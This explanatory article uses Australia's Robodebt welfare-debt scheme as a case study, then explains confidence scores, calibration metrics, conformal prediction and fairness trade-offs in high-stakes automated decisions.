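# Confidence, quality testing and calibrated trust in high-stakes automated decisions

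## Why do high-stakes automated decisions need more than an accurate system?

Governments, hospitals and banks use computer systems to sort cases and, increasingly, to decide them. An automated decision is a decision about a person or case that a system makes, or in practice settles, without fresh human judgement. In decision support, a person uses the system's output as advice and then decides. Developers usually judge these systems by accuracy, the share of cases they get right, and an inaccurate system should not be used for important decisions. But high overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular output is right, or what the official or doctor who receives it will do with it. An Australian welfare scheme that ended in a public inquiry shows how much both can matter.

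### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services pursued current and former welfare recipients for supposed overpayments under a scheme commonly known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Commissioner Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme arose and why it lasted. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview in which Holmes explains the method.

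Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office held only the total an employer had reported for a period, often the whole financial year. An automated system compared this total with the recipient's own declarations and prompted the recipient to explain any difference online. If the recipient did not answer, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period. Where the average was higher than the income a recipient could have before their benefit was reduced, the department assumed it had overpaid them and raised a debt.

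Robodebt's income averaging gives the correct result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have uneven earnings, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

In an invented example, a woman earns $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December and claims no benefit. From January to June she has no work, truthfully declares zero income and draws benefit for 13 fortnights. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. Her employer reports $13,000 for the financial year. The system takes that figure and her declarations as input, and its model, the step that turns input into output, divides $13,000 by 26 fortnights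 to get $500 each. The system assigns $500 to every fortnight of her jobless half-year, which is $350 over the threshold, and so calculates an overpayment of $175 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,275. A 10 per cent penalty, which the department did add to such debts, brings the total to $2,502.50, although she owes nothing.

Many modern systems would attach a confidence score, a number for how likely the output is to be right. Robodebt calculated an amount but gave no indication of how reliable it was. Its threshold for action was also crude, since any excess produced by averaging was enough. The next step is routing, which sends a case to a person or lets the system finish it. Robodebt routed cases through a letter and a website. If the woman had moved and never saw the letter, the system raised the debt automatically. If she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned $13,000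 that year, she still got the debt, because nobody had warned her how the department would use her answer. In most cases the design included no human reviewer. She could then have money deducted from her current benefit, be visited by a debt collector or lose her tax refund.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers made the checks that the scheme lacked. According to the Commission, they reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies, and would contact the recipient and demand detailed pay records from the employer before raising a debt. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to recipients, so that the job of validating the calculations passed from staff to the citizens affected (University of Queensland, *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, 2022). Many could not do it, because the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months and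 the scheme reached back about five years. Staff also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to push people online.

No one properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch in September 2016, although only about 40 per cent of people in them had made contact. By late January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 recipients, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process, had debts based on averaging.

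The failure went beyond engineering. In late 2014 in-house lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no new law was needed. Members of the appeals tribunal later set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned; the department corrected those cases and kept averaging. Holmes wrote of dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis, which a better model would not have fixed. The government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, and later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

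Robodebt used fixed rules and no machine learning. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that it was not technically an AI system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that Robodebt's harms were entirely predictable because the algorithm was simple. Anyone could have worked through the example above by hand. A machine-learning model derives its rule from past examples, and often nobody can tell from that rule which people it will fail, so the checks that Robodebt lacked matter more for such models.

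The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek review, plain explanations of how the process works, business rules open to independent experts, and a body to audit such systems. According to the Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), Robodebt prompted a federal consultation on automated decision-making. An opinion piece in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that the reforms had still not come, and described newer programs in which even a tribunal can only order another assessment, which the system again decides.

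### What makes a setting sensitive

A setting is sensitive when an error can do serious or hard-to-reverse harm to someone's health, liberty, income or rights. Some serious errors can be reversed. A wrongly refused loan may be costly, but it may still be possible to correct it a week later, whereas a missed tumour may not be correctable. Robodebt's refunds returned money, but they came years after families had received demands at Christmas, and after the press had reported a young man's suicide.

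Automation can also spread a mistake well beyond the cases one careless officer handles, because a faulty rule repeats it wherever the same circumstances occur. Robodebt went from a limited release with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. Errors are also more dangerous when the people affected cannot easily spot and challenge them. Robodebt's notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients who suspected a mistake could not point to where it was.

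The line between automated decisions and decision support is less firm than the two definitions suggest. A Senate committee, in the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, describes a range: a system may make the decision, make an interim one, recommend one, guide an official through the relevant facts and law, or only help to find the facts. An official is formally free to reject a recommendation, but if she has two minutes per file and no access to the underlying evidence, the recommendation will probably settle the case, and the decision is in effect automated. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would confine AI to a supporting role in high-risk operations, but they also require that human choices really shape the outcome, which an official's job title does not establish.

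### Why an average does not settle the case

Suppose a system gets 95 per cent of 10,000 cases right. It is right in 99 per cent of the 9,000 cases that concern people with steady pay, but in only 59 per cent of the 1,000 that concern people with irregular pay. The overall figure is accurate, but it is close to useless for a casual worker, since the system does little better than a coin toss on cases like hers. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, warns that in medicine, too, results for a whole population can conceal failure in a subgroup.

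Overall accuracy can also mislead when a condition is rare. If a disease affects one person in a thousand, a screening system that catches 99 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people will flag 99 people who are ill and 4,995 who are not among every 100,000 it screens. The system gives the correct result for about 95 per cent of the people screened, but about 98 per cent of those it flags are healthy, and a doctor seeing a flagged patient needs to know the second figure.

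Testers should report results for narrower and narrower groups, but, as Kelly concedes, the groups soon become too small to measure. Some uncertainty about the individual always remains, so in practice it matters whether the system can flag the cases where that uncertainty is large.

### Confidence, evaluation and trust

Confidence assessment estimates how likely a system's output is to be right in a single case. Quality evaluation tests the inputs, the model and the whole system in use to show whether people should believe that estimate. Trust calibration matches people's trust and behavior to how reliable the system is, both overall and in each case.

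Users cannot rely on a system's confidence scores until those scores have been compared with real outcomes. A system can report 95 per cent confidence in outputs that are right 70 per cent of the time, and users cannot tell this from the score alone. The match between reported confidence and actual accuracy is called score calibration. Scores that are well calibrated at one hospital may still be misleading at another with different patients.

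Testing can measure how often a system is wrong, but without a measure of confidence in each output, an agency doesn't know which outputs are likely to be wrong. If careful tests show that 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, the agency can either check every case and lose the savings from automation, or accept the errors.

Even a system with good scores and thorough tests will do harm if the reviewer approves everything or overrules it on a hunch. But telling reviewers to trust the system wisely does not help much if they have no evidence to judge it by. Kelly similarly argues that without validation under real conditions, clinicians may withhold trust or misplace it.

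Robodebt failed at each of these points, although a rough confidence signal was possible. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that an average could support a debt only with further evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. A system could have applied that advice to each case by checking whether the pay was steady and whether the dates matched, then sent the doubtful files to an officer. The officer would still have needed the time and the authority to drop a debt.

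### Trust, reliance and their failures

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of the psychology, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the system's output. Beliefs shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk under pressure may follow advice she distrusts. Surveys of trust therefore cannot show on their own whether people use a system well.

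Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See equate it with capability and plot people's trust against it. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They also consider resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. A reviewer who trusts the 95 per cent system above equally for steady and irregular earners has the right level of trust on average but poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system. Robodebt's data-matching found real discrepancies between two sets of records, but a discrepancy did not necessarily mean a debt. Health Education England's *Key concept*, guidance for the British health service, draws on interviews with people in the field and takes a compatible view, that high confidence in every output is undesirable even when a product has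 earned trust.

Most authors who discuss failures of reliance cite Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation, often because of false alarms. Users of the screening system above, which raises some fifty false flags for every true one, would soon learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever role remains.

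Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

For a single output, over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Patterns matter more than single mistakes, because a doctor who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally follow a wrong output, and may still have acted sensibly. Automation bias is a pattern of over-reliance, a tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement even where the algorithm has the better record, particularly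 after seeing it make a mistake. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that research had found both under-use and over-reliance to be frequent. A campaign to raise trust in general would therefore reduce under-use but increase over-reliance.

### What automation leaves to people

The usual remedy for an unreliable system is to put a person in charge of it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is harder than it sounds. She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong.

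People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge observed that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same objection applies to a tick-box at the end of a case file. Taking over from the system is also difficult. Automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts, because skills decay without practice and operators need those skills when the process is already behaving strangely.

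An organisation installs an automated system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, with more exact criteria, the operator cannot retrace its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". She also thought that operators do not always defer to the system. At one plant she knew of, staff on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

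A caseworker has more time than an operator whose reactor is out of control. She can stop, ask for a payslip and think about the case overnight, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly to her. The rest of the argument applies fairly well. If a system settles the routine cases and passes on only the doubtful ones, she no longer sees the ordinary cases that taught her to recognise an unusual one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

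## What does a confidence score mean, and how is it checked?

Nobody can check a confidence score of 0.8 on a single case, because the output turns out to be either right or wrong. Testers instead collect many outputs with that score, find out what really happened, and count. For good score calibration, about 80 per cent of them must be right, and the same match must hold at every other score:

P(output is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

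The vertical bar means "given that". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They point out that a finite number of cases can never verify it exactly, because scores vary continuously and hardly any two outputs share the same one. Testers therefore group outputs with similar scores into bins.

The definition covers only the system's top-ranked answer. If a diagnostic system gives pneumonia 0.70 and a tumour 0.10, the usual check tests only the 0.70, although a doctor deciding whether to order a scan may care more about the 0.10. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), which measured the calibration of six image-recognition models, tests only the top-ranked answer because this is more practical.

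### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose an agency audits 1,000 decisions by a system that uses only three scores.

| Score | Decisions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The system is right in 780 cases, so its accuracy is 78 per cent. A reliability diagram plots the score along the bottom and the observed accuracy up the side. The points for a perfectly calibrated system would lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, as those for 0.95 and 0.80 do here, and points above it indicate underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues mention, the diagram does not show how many outputs each point represents, so a large gap may rest on a handful of cases.

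Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (share of outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

For the agency's system, this gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055, so the scores are off by 5.5 percentage points on average. But for files scored 0.80, the gap is 10 points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.10.

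ECE also depends on how the tester divides the scores into bins. A bin for scores between 0.70 and 0.80 might hold 100 outputs scored 0.71, of which 79 are right, and 100 scored 0.79, of which 71 are right. The average score and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though both scores are off by 0.08 and the outputs with the higher score are right less often.

In small samples, ECE can make a good system look bad. If a perfectly calibrated system gives ten outputs a score of 0.95, the share that is right may be 100 per cent, 90 per cent or lower, but it can't be 95 per cent. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance differences add up when they might otherwise have cancelled. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases each time, and the usual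 version of ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, systematically showed large errors. They found that bins holding equal numbers of cases give a more accurate estimate. When used to choose the best method of correcting the scores of ten image models, standard ECE was right three times, and an estimator that Roelofs and colleagues designed was right seven times. A hospital that audits 200 cases should therefore compare its ECE with the value that chance alone would produce.

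### Why calibration is not enough

If the agency's system instead gave every output a score of 0.78 and was right 78 per cent of the time, its ECE would be zero. But the scores would be useless for deciding which files an officer should read, because every file would have the same one. They would lack discrimination, which is the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones.

Testers often measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant system has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the agency's original system has an AUC of about 0.69. If officers take over the original system's 200 lowest-scored decisions, 660 of the remaining 800 (82.5 per cent) are right.

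The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the score p and the result y, where y is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower average is better. A correct output with a confidence score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. Over the agency's 1,000 decisions, the average is 0.160.

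*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score. Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks under existing scoring systems by forecasting something other than what they believed. His score removes that incentive. A forecaster who thinks rain has a 70 per cent chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.30 if she reports 1. Brier's original version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those in common use today. He also tabulated 85 forecasts. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more, it rained about half the time, which suggests they were overconfident.

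The Brier score splits into three parts. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits the result to Murphy in 1973, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation for scores in bins:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is higher when the scores sort cases better. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by one minus itself, and it does not depend on the scores. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which for the agency's system is 0.00425 − 0.0156 + 0.1716 = 0.16025. The constant system has zero reliability and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.1716. The agency's system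 has the worse ECE but the better Brier score, and an agency that wants to sort its files should prefer it.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) warns against treating a low Brier score as proof of good calibration and against comparing scores from different populations. In its simulations, perfect predictions of smoking had a median score of 0.168, while predictions of another condition that were deliberately 10 points too high had a lower (better) score of 0.064, only because that condition was easier to predict. Comparisons make sense between systems that handle the same cases, but the tester should also look at the reliability diagram.

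### Where scores come from

A neural network that sorts cases into categories ends by computing a number of any size, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into scores by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These scores look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to one, apart from rounding, but the arithmetic does not ensure that outputs with a score of 0.84 are right 84 per cent of the time.

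Other kinds of model distort their scores differently. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, treats every piece of evidence as independent, so it counts overlapping evidence twice and pushes scores towards 0 and 1. A random forest averages many decision trees and rarely produces an extreme score, because that would require nearly all the trees to agree. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows both patterns on the same data.

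Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) found in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* that neural networks' predictions were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a small, older network with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate but less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for the small one.

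Guo and colleagues' explanation for this overconfidence is based on how networks are trained. Developers usually train a network to reduce a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the score that it gives to the correct answer. At a score of 0.90 the penalty is 0.105, and at 0.99 it is 0.010. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by raising its confidence. It then makes mistakes on new cases with the same high confidence. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the penalty on those images rose. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did those trained with less weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

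Overconfidence has causes other than model size. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that even logistic regression, a small, old type of model, is inherently overconfident. It also cites work that attributes neural networks' high confidence on cases far from anything in the training data to one of their common building blocks. Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, repeats a press account of a US Air Force target-recognition model that was 90 per cent confident but right only 25 per cent of the time.

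In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image models and found that the newest were among the best calibrated, which suggested that the trend of 2017 had ended. Hekler and colleagues then found underconfidence in a still newer generation. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, classified 86.2 per cent of images correctly, but its scores were too low, with an ECE of 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older model, classified 81.8 per cent correctly, with an ECE of 0.038. Overconfidence is common in raw scores, so a buyer should check for it, but cannot assume it and mark every score down. Language models can also express their confidence in words, and need separate tests.

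### Correcting the scores

Developers can often correct inaccurate confidence scores without changing the model. They take cases with known outcomes that they did not use to train the model, and fit a rule that converts raw scores into more accurate ones.

Platt scaling, which suits yes-or-no questions, fits a smooth S-shaped curve. It takes the model's logit z and computes

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)),

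where the developer chooses a and b to fit the known outcomes. The number a stretches or squeezes the scores, and b moves them all up or down.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 give scores of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The order of the scores stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

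If the agency's decisions are yes-or-no, the best single temperature for its system is about 1.4. This changes scores of 0.95 to 0.89, 0.80 to 0.73 and 0.60 to 0.57, and cuts ECE from 0.055 to about 0.019. The correction is imperfect because it also lowers the 0.60 scores, which were already correct. Platt's extra parameter b would barely help in this example.

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It fits a series of steps to the outcomes as closely as possible, provided that a higher raw score never receives a lower corrected one. For the agency, it would map 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.70 and leave 0.60 unchanged, which brings ECE on these 1,000 cases to zero. If only 174 of the 300 outputs scored 0.80 had been right, their accuracy would have been 58 per cent, below the 60 per cent for outputs scored 0.60. Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give all 500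 outputs a score of 0.588. Because the method is so flexible, it fits chance patterns in the data when there are few cases, so the developer must test the corrected scores on fresh cases.

In the tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent, while isotonic regression reduced it to 4.99. A variant of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.49. No method is best in every case, however. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, isotonic regression did best on four of five models, and temperature scaling failed on models built from decision trees and trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Isotonic regression also cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for the rain forecasts in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), a study by Nizri,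 Azaria and colleagues. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression was better than temperature scaling on everyday photographs, but that temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods on four sets of medical images. The smallest of those sets had 780 images, and small samples favour simple methods. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark for calibration methods, covers more than a dozen that a developer could try on local data.

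None of these corrections adds information about a case. Perfect correction would lower the agency's Brier score only from 0.160 to 0.156, and AUC would stay at 0.69. The agency needs better inputs or a better model to sort the files more accurately.

### Uncertainty in the world and ignorance in the model

A score of 0.6 that an applicant will repay a loan can reflect two kinds of uncertainty, which an ordinary confidence score mixes together. Researchers call the uncertainty aleatoric when the outcome itself is uncertain. For example, six in ten people with exactly these records may repay, and more training data would not change that. The uncertainty is epistemic when the training data contains few similar cases, which leaves the model little basis for any score.

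More training cases of the same kind reduce uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty. The boundary between the two depends on what data the system has. If a welfare agency has only a worker's annual income, her fortnightly earnings appear random, but her payslips would show what she earned each fortnight.

An ensemble gives a rough way to tell whether a score is uncertain because the outcome is hard to predict from the available facts or because of gaps in what the model has learned. The developer trains several models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and compares their outputs. Suppose five models give one applicant 0.60, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.60, and another 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25. Both averages are 0.60. The models agree on the first applicant, which suggests that the outcome is hard to predict.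 They have learned conflicting rules that apply to the second, which suggests gaps in their learning, and an officer should review the file before anyone relies on the average.

Differences between training runs are often larger than people expect. In Davis's example, a classifier averages 85 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of one point between runs, so its accuracy may be anywhere from 82 to 88 per cent depending only on random settings. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members reduces some of this variation and often improves calibration too, but it requires running several models.

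But agreement is weak evidence when all the models in an ensemble learned from the same records, because they can share the same gaps. If none of the records came from casual workers, for example, five models can agree on a wrong answer for a casual worker.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set will contain the right one. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace it to work by Gammerman, Vovk and their group in the 1990s. In the most widely used version, split conformal prediction (Bellotti and Zhao call it inductive), the developer proceeds as follows.

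1. Train a model on one set of cases and set aside another, the calibration set, which the model never sees. Say it has 999 cases with known answers.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each calibration case, which measures how badly the true answer fits the model's expectations. A common choice is one minus the score that the model gave to the true answer. If the patient had disease B and the model gave B 0.70, the nonconformity score is 0.30.
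3. Put the 999 nonconformity scores in order and choose a cut-off. For an error target of 10 per cent, multiply 999 + 1 by 0.9 to get 900, and take the 900th smallest.
4. For a new patient, try each possible disease in turn and keep all those whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.84, the set includes every disease to which the model gives a confidence score of at least 0.16. A patient with scores of 0.05 for A, 0.62 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.25 for D gets the set {B, D}. A patient with a score of 0.97 for B gets {B}. If the scores for A, B, C and D are 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, the set contains all four diseases, and the doctor learns that the model has not ruled any of them out.

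The guarantee is that a new case's set will contain the true answer with a probability of at least 90 per cent:

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − error target

The proof is short. Add the new patient to the 999 calibration cases and rank all 1,000 by the nonconformity score of their true answers. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It falls in the first 900 with a probability of 900 in 1,000, and in exactly those places its score is no higher than the cut-off. (Ties can only raise the probability.)

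The argument holds even if the model is poor and its scores are not calibrated. A poor model meets the error target by producing large sets. Bellotti and Zhao note that a target of zero errors would put every possible answer into every set. Users should therefore judge a conformal system by the size of its sets.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the old ones would not change the probabilities. This is a weaker assumption than most statistical methods need, but it can fail in real settings. Bellotti and Zhao describe a lender that builds a credit model on existing cardholders, mostly older men, and applies it to younger applicants, more of whom are women. They also advise testing the hit rate in practice, since programming errors can break the guarantee too. In one experiment they show, the conformal method fell slightly short of its target.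 Some shortfall is normal with any one calibration set. With 999 cases, the true long-run rate will usually lie between 88 and 92 per cent.

The 90 per cent is an average over all possible patients. Bellotti and Zhao explain a set {B, D} at the 95 per cent level by telling the doctor that the patient has B or D with a probability of 95 per cent. This is a natural reading, but the theorem does not guarantee that probability for an individual patient. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 welfare claimants have steady pay and 100 have irregular pay. If the sets contain the right answer for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, they are right for 900 people and the 90 per cent guarantee holds, even though they are right for only 45 per cent of claimants with irregular pay.

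A developer can make the guarantee hold within groups known in advance by giving each group its own calibration set and cut-off, but each group needs enough cases. With nine calibration cases and a 10 per cent error target, the cut-off is the largest of the nine scores. With eight, the method has to put every answer in the set. This approach can't extend the guarantee to individuals, because a person whose exact circumstances occur only once has no calibration set.

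### When the cases change

Recalibration and conformal prediction both learn from past cases, so either can fail when new cases differ from those, a problem called distribution shift. Hekler and colleagues tested this with 19 kinds of damage to photographs, such as fog, blur and compression, each at five levels of severity. The older models were already overconfident and became more so as the damage increased. Calibration error fell for the newer models, because their confidence had started out too low and damage lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence.

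Correcting the scores beforehand removed this protective underconfidence. At the worst level of image damage, EVA, one of the newer models, had an ECE 0.034 higher with temperature scaling fitted on clean images than with no correction. On skin lesion images, even the newer models lost their advantage, and calibration error rose along with classification error. Hekler and colleagues attribute the earlier resilience to training on vast numbers of similar photographs, which are rarely available in medicine.

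When only the mix of cases changes, arithmetic can sometimes correct the scores. Suppose that at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients have a disease, 20 per cent of patients with a score of 0.20 have it. The evidence behind that score multiplies the starting odds of disease by 2.25. At a clinic where 2 per cent of patients have the disease, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 4 per cent. The clinic can convert every score this way, without retraining the model, if its sick patients resemble the hospital's sick patients and its healthy patients resemble the hospital's healthy ones.

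When the signs of illness themselves have changed, or nobody knows what has changed, the clinic has to collect outcomes for its own recent cases and refit the correction. That works where outcomes are known quickly, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan goes bad. Minderer and colleagues found that the image models with the best calibration on familiar data also tended to have the best calibration on unfamiliar data, so choosing a well-calibrated model gives some protection before new outcomes come in.

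### Rare outcomes

If a disease affects one person in a thousand, a system that gives everyone a risk of 0.1 per cent has perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.001, but it does not identify anyone who has the disease. Hoessly points out that giving everyone the average risk always produces a low Brier score when the outcome is very rare or very common, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from a low score alone.

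Testers can instead compare the system with the constant prediction on the same cases. The agency's score of 0.160 is only about 7 per cent better than the constant system's 0.1716, a small gain that neither score shows on its own. Hoessly cautions that a small improvement doesn't prove that a model is bad, because even perfect predictions will barely beat the constant if everyone's true risk is close to the average.

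Very low scores are still hard to test because so few events occur. Among 1,000 people with a score of 0.1 per cent, a tester expects one case of the disease, and finding none or three would not be surprising. Even 10,000 people yield only about ten cases. It is more practical to test the highest scores, where events are more common and decisions depend on the score, and to admit that the very low scores are largely untested.

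Conformal sets have the same weakness. If 99.9 per cent of people are healthy, a system that always returns {healthy} meets a 90 per cent target but misses everyone who has the disease. The developer can protect these patients by setting a separate cut-off using only their cases. This requires the hospital to have enough such cases and to accept larger sets for everyone else.

### Groups with different base rates

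Good overall calibration can hide poor calibration within groups, much as overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy within them. Suppose 1,000 outputs are scored 0.80. Of these, 800 concern people with steady pay, and 680 of those are right. The other 200 concern people with irregular pay, and 120 of those are right. In total, 800 of the 1,000 outputs are right, which matches the score, but accuracy is 85 per cent for people with steady pay and 60 per cent for people with irregular pay. The agency can correct the scores separately for each group if it has enough cases and the law allows it to use group membership.

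If a score means the same thing for everyone, the system generally cannot also make mistakes at the same rate in each group, as many people would expect a fair system to do. The proofs of this came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given label meant about the same risk in both groups.

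Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why both sides could be right. Imagine an agency that flags files for investigation in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people really have been overpaid, and in group B, 200. These shares, 50 and 20 per cent, are the base rates. In both groups the system catches 80 per cent of the overpaid people, and in both, 80 per cent of the people it flags have been overpaid. In group A it therefore catches 400 people and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who owe nothing, which is 20 per cent. In group B it catches 160 and wrongly flags 40 of 800, which is 5 per cent. An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation. In general, with b for the base rate:

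false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × share caught

Precision is the share of flagged people who are truly overpaid. If two groups have the same precision and the same share of overpaid people caught, but the share of people who are overpaid (b) differs between them, their false-positive rates must also differ.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a version of this result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Suppose that scores are calibrated within each group, that innocent people have the same average score x in both groups, and that overpaid people have the same average score y in both. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate b, so b = (1 − b)x + by, which rearranges to b/(1 − b) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups,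 so their base rates must be equal. The base rates can differ only if prediction is perfect, where x is 0 and y is 1.

Better prediction reduces the conflict. If the system in the example caught 95 per cent of overpaid people and 95 per cent of its flags were correct, the false-positive rates would be 5 and 1.25 per cent. One rate would still be four times the other, but far fewer innocent people in either group would face an investigation.

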